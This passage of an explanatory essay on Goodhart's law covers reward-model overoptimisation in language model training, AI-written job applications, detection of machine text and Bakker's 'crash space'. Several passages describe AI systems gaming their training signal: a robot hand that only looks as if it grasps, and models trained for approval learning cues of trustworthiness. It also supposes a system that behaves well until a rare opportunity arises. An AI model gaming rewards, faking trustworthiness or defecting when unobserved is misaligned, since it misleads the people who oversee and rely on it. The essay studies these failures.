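Jamming a barometer to prevent a storm is an example of the causal variant. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a subtler one, in which scores on two tests correlate partly because both depend on general test-taking skill. If a teacher trains that skill in every pupil, it varies less between them, and a score on one test becomes a weaker cue to the score on the other. The Hanoi bounty belongs with the adversarial variant, since the authorities' payment gave rat catchers a reason to collect tails without killing the rats.

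Regressional and extremal failures can arise simply from choosing the highest scores, without dishonesty or intervention. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), regressional failures seem the easiest to deal with, because Bayes' rule can correct for them. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate, because a cue may work well over the whole familiar range and then fail abruptly beyond it.

### Why stronger selection widens the gap

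Suppose a score is the target plus noise, and that the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The expected target for a case with score s is then:

E(target | s) = s × Var(target) / (Var(target) + Var(noise)) = s/2

A case that scores 4 therefore has an expected target value of 2. A target of 2 with noise of 2 is much more likely than a target of 4 with no noise, because a value of 4 is extremely rare for either the target or the noise.

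The gap between the score and the expected target is also s/2, so it grows with the score. Choosing the highest scorer from a larger group gives a higher score and therefore a larger expected error.

| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected target | Expected target of the truly best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

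The cue also becomes less useful for comparing the candidates that remain. Score and target correlate at 0.71 among all candidates, but only about 0.30 among the top 1% by score. Halving each score corrects the prediction but doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't help to find a better candidate.

Choosing from more candidates still helps in this example, because the winner's expected target value keeps rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether it helps depends on how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The law is more likely to hold when large errors are too common.

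A cruder example shows that rare errors can matter. Suppose a score equals the target exactly, except that a fault adds 10 points to one case in a thousand. The highest-scoring of 10 candidates has an expected target of about 1.5, and the highest-scoring of 100 about 2.3. With 1,000 candidates, the expected target falls to about 1.4, because the top scorer usually has the fault. A check of a few dozen random cases would probably find no errors.

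### Optimising a language model against a learned reward

People cannot judge every answer a language model gives in training. Developers instead have people pick the better answer in some pairs, and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict these choices. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a cue to the target, which is the quality of the answer.

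In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

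They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far the new distribution of answers is from the original one. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. True quality first rose and then fell as optimisation increased, following these curves:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

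R is the gain in true quality, α reflects the early improvement, and β reflects the later loss. In the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the gain would peak at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

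Larger reward models could withstand more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original answers worked much like stopping early. The penalty did not improve true quality at a given distance from those answers, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

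Normally distributed noise cannot explain the fall, because true quality would have kept rising with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant. For instance, if longer answers were better in all the comparisons, a reward model could learn to favour length and keep favouring it in answers that are far too long. The experiment may understate the problem, because people's choices are only a cue to what they want. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

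The effect also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, and it measures quality by GPT-4's preferences. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results too. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so length was probably not the only misleading cue.

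Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theory, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of log M and K sets the limit, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. The reason is similar to the one behind the table of candidates above, where the best of many random draws improves more and more slowly as the number of draws grows. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%. Ten times as much data justifies raising the permitted divergence by about 2.3, and raising it further risks over-optimisation.

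They tested the part about data with a reward model of 70 billion parameters as the standard of quality and smaller ones of 0.6 to 4 billion as the cue. For the smallest, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. But plain log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment supports strongly diminishing returns better than it supports the exact formula. The researchers also found each peak by looking at the true scores, which developers do not have, so developers could easily stop too early or too late.

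In 2025, Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed a more cautious alternative to best-of-n selection, which gives less weight to scores the reward model has little basis for. They proved that, under their assumptions, extra candidates do not make its results worse. Developers can also collect new comparisons on the optimised model's current answers. Gao and colleagues' formula implies that splitting the training into k such rounds would add β·d·log k to the final quality, but they derived this from simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

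### Cover letters after language models

Language models also made it easy to produce cues that used to take effort. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Employers there have little time to check applicants. According to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, they receive around 60 applications within a few minutes.

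Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the worker spent on it. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on bids of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it predicted effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

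Afterwards, employers were willing to pay much less for tailored proposals, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the person they hired would finish the work. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort, the reverse of the earlier pattern.

To estimate what this does to hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from the earlier data, in which tailoring correlated with ability at 0.55. They then simulated the same market without proposals, which represents a complete loss of the signal rather than the market observed after 2023. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers lost almost nothing, because a 5% fall in wages roughly made up for hiring less able workers. They may therefore have little incentive to repair a cue whose failure mostly harms applicants.

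*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) used data from the same platform and found that access to the AI tool made letters more tailored and increased callbacks. Workers who had written poorly before improved the most, which is the kind of change that removes the cost difference in Spence's model.

*Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved application letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. The models mostly improved standardised passages that had little influence on recruiters anyway. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they valued good letters written by people more highly, though they can act on this only if they can tell which letters people wrote.

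*Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast page about a forthcoming paper by the economist Bo Cowgill, describes conditions under which generative AI hides differences in skill and others under which it reveals them more sharply. The last row of the table for Spence's model is an example of AI revealing them, because able workers gain more from the tool than others do. The results from Freelancer.com suggest that AI hides them, at least in short proposals.

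Scientific writing has changed in a similar way. In 2025, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues examined papers that researchers had posted online before peer review. Among papers written without language models, more complex writing went with a higher chance of later publication in a journal. Among papers that showed signs of a language model, it went with a lower chance. An editor who still treats complex writing as a cue to careful work would therefore tend to favour weaker papers in the second group. The evidence is limited because software had to infer from the text who had used a language model, and because publication is itself an imperfect cue to quality.

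### Cues to a human author and to a mind

Readers could correct for how little effort machine-written text takes if they recognised it. Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman tested whether people can recognise it in six experiments with 4,600 participants, published in 2023. Participants read short self-descriptions of the kind people post on job, rental and dating sites, and did little better than chance at telling which ones a language model had written.

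The participants' mistakes were predictable, however, because they took first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human author, although these were poor cues. The researchers could therefore select machine-written texts with these features, as could anyone else who knows which cues readers use. Participants judged these texts to be human more often than texts that people had written.

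Conversation didn't help judges much in a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, even though it gave them more evidence. Participants chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5 over the actual person 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, and chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time. The test was short, and judges often relied on small talk, which language models reproduce especially well.

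People attribute minds to things on far weaker evidence than conversation. In 1944 Marianne Simmel and Fritz Heider, who had given Brunswik the idea of the lens, showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle. Nearly everyone described the shapes as characters who chased, fought or hid. Movement like this is a good cue that a living thing has a goal, but an animator can give the same movement to shapes that have none.

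Language models raise the same difficulty for researchers who want to know whether a system can feel anything. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls it the gaming problem. Behaviour such as describing or avoiding pain can be evidence of feeling in an animal. A model that has learned from human writing can reproduce such descriptions whether or not it feels anything, so they are much weaker evidence in its case. The usual cues therefore cannot settle whether the model has feelings.

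### Bakker's "crash space"

In 2015 the novelist R. Scott Bakker, who also writes about the philosophy of mind, drew a broader conclusion from such failures in "Crash Space", a short story about people who can adjust their own brains. He has since applied its argument to artificial intelligence. People can predict and explain one another while knowing almost nothing about brains, he argues, because they use cues such as a hesitation, a blush or an apology. These cues work because the people who give them and the people who read them have similar brains, which connect the outward sign to the hidden state in similar ways.

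The similarity between human minds never varied much, so our ancestors didn't need to know that it mattered. People therefore have no built-in warning for when it is missing. If someone alters a mind so that it apologises without changing what it does next, the apology looks the same as before. Bakker calls this situation crash space, where familiar tools seem to suit the problem but no longer solve it.

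Changing minds is more serious, in his view, than changing the surroundings, which usually breaks only a few cues at a time, because it affects every situation in which people deal with those minds. Different alterations could also break different cues, so experience with one altered mind would be a poor guide to the next. If engineers keep changing minds, people may not have time to learn the new cues before those stop working too. Suppose it takes six months to learn which cues work for a new system. If developers replace the system every two years, people have valid cues for three-quarters of the time. If they replace it every eight months, the share falls to a quarter.

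Reward training further supports the argument. A developer who optimises a system for human approval selects for whatever makes people approve, including the cues they associate with honesty and understanding. The asphalt resembled water by chance, whereas a system trained in this way could come to resemble a trustworthy person because people rely on those cues.

### How far people learn new cues

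Bakker's argument is weakest where it assumes that people cannot find replacements for cues that fail. In 2025, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer asked people to judge whether 300 articles were written by humans or language models. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article, even though the researchers had included machine text rewritten to avoid detection. The five used some cues that people had only recently begun to notice, such as words that the models favour.

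This does not contradict the experiments of Jakesch and his colleagues, who tested ordinary participants on shorter texts from older models. People who use a language model every day see many examples whose origin they know, and this gives them the accurate feedback they need to learn a valid cue. But five readers are a small group, and their cues apply to the models of that time. Developers can also train a model to avoid telltale words, and applicants can edit them out.

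Institutions can also switch from a cue that is easy to produce to one that is harder to imitate. Cui and her colleagues found that employers on Freelancer.com came to rely more on workers' past reviews as cover letters became less informative. In late 2025, the main preprint server for computer science stopped accepting survey and opinion papers that no journal or conference had reviewed, after receiving large numbers of submissions that language models had made easy to write.

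The replacement cue may be much weaker than the original. Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics, such as a worker's reputation on the platform, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Workers must also complete a job before they can earn a review, so relying on reviews makes it harder for able newcomers to find work.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued in 2003 that the simple rules psychologists study would fail against people who respond to them: "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another." Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), who recount this objection in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, reply that opponents are hard to predict, and that simple rules often do well when prediction is difficult. They describe a computer tournament of ten strategies across 969 environments, with up to 80% of the payoffs hidden from the players. One of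 the simple rules is to pick the action with the highest average payoff, regardless of what the opponent wants. The tournament is a fair test of rules for uncertain competition, but it doesn't test rules for catching liars, because some payoffs were hidden but none were falsified.

How well people can replace a broken cue depends largely on whether they ever find out the truth. An employer learns whether the worker finished the job, and someone who uses an AI system can check whether it did what it said it would. In such cases, Bakker's argument implies that people will make harmful mistakes for a while after each change, but won't necessarily fail permanently. Rare events are harder to deal with, such as when a system that has behaved well stops doing so because an unusual opportunity arises, because people may see no examples to learn from.

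Nobody gets such feedback about whether a system has experiences, because no later outcome could show whether a judgment was right. In a 2024 survey of 300 Americans by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, about two-thirds attributed at least some experience to ChatGPT, and those who used it more attributed more. The survey cannot show whether use changed people's minds or whether people who already held such views used it more. Either way, familiarity with ChatGPT did not bring people to agree on an answer.
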